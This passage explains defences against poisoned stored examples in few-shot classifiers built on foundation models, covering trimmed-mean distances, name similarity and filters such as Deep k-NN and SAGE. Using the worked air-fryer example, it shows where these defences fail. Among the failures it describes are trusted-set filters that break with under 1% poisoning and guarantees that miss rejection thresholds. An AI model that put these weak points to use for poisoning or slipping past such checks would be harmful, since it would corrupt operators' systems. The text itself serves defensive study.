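One defence limits how much a few examples can matter. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, measure the distance from an input to every stored example of a class, discard the largest and smallest distances, and average the rest. Suppose the five distances are 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8. Without the extremes, the average is 2.4. If an attacker can replace any one example with anything at all, the worst possible results are

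(2.0 + 2.2 + 2.4) / 3 = 2.2

(2.4 + 2.6 + 2.8) / 3 = 2.6

An ordinary average has no such upper limit, since an attacker can raise it by any amount with one very distant example. If every other class stays above 2.6 in its own worst case, no single replacement can change which class is nearest.

The method also uses a model such as CLIP to measure how similar the input is to the class's name. An attacker who controls only the examples can't alter this similarity. With up to three corrupted examples, the method guaranteed a correct answer for 92% of test images from tieredImageNet, compared with 70% for an earlier method that ignores the names.

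L2AC has no such protection. With k = 5, five bad examples out of 100 could make up the entire vote for certain inputs. PM-Net leaves out the highest and lowest of its estimates, and the same idea would help L2AC with the air fryer stored as a toaster. If the vote ignored the most similar example, the next three would again score 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30, and the system would reject the product.

Another defence is to search the stored examples for suspicious ones. Deep k-NN, which *SAGE* (2026) describes, flags an example if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. It would miss the air fryer among the toasters while the list has no air fryer class, because the air fryer's neighbours are also labelled as toasters. Once the shop adds air fryers, the example's neighbours will probably be air fryers and the check can find it, so an operator should repeat the check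 after every addition.

Some methods compare new examples with a trusted set, which the operator believes to be clean. *SAGE* cites a test of five such methods, all of which failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. One did worse than random guessing with a single bad image among 100. *SAGE* instead learns from both confirmed good and confirmed bad examples, so an operator who finds a corrupted example should keep a labelled copy outside the known set.

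Counts of removed examples are weak evidence that a filter works, because they don't show how many of those examples were poisoned. In *From Theory to Practice* (2025), which examines poisoned examples in prompts for classifying health posts, a filter flagged 873 of 50,285 examples. But it was set to flag roughly the 2% that stood out most, so it would have flagged about as many in a clean collection.

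None of these studies appears to test a classifier that also rejects novel inputs. In Oldewage and colleagues' 2022 experiments, every test image belonged to a known class, and Lai and colleagues guarantee only which known class ranks first. Their bounds could also cover rejection if the whole range of possible distances fell on one side of the rejection limit. In the example above, the average distance could range from 2.2 to 2.6. If the system rejects inputs beyond 2.5, one corrupted example could turn an acceptance into a rejection, even though the nearest class stays the same. With a limit of 3, the input would still be accepted. The guarantee also assumes a fixed number of classes and examples, but in a system that admits classes automatically, inputs can add both.
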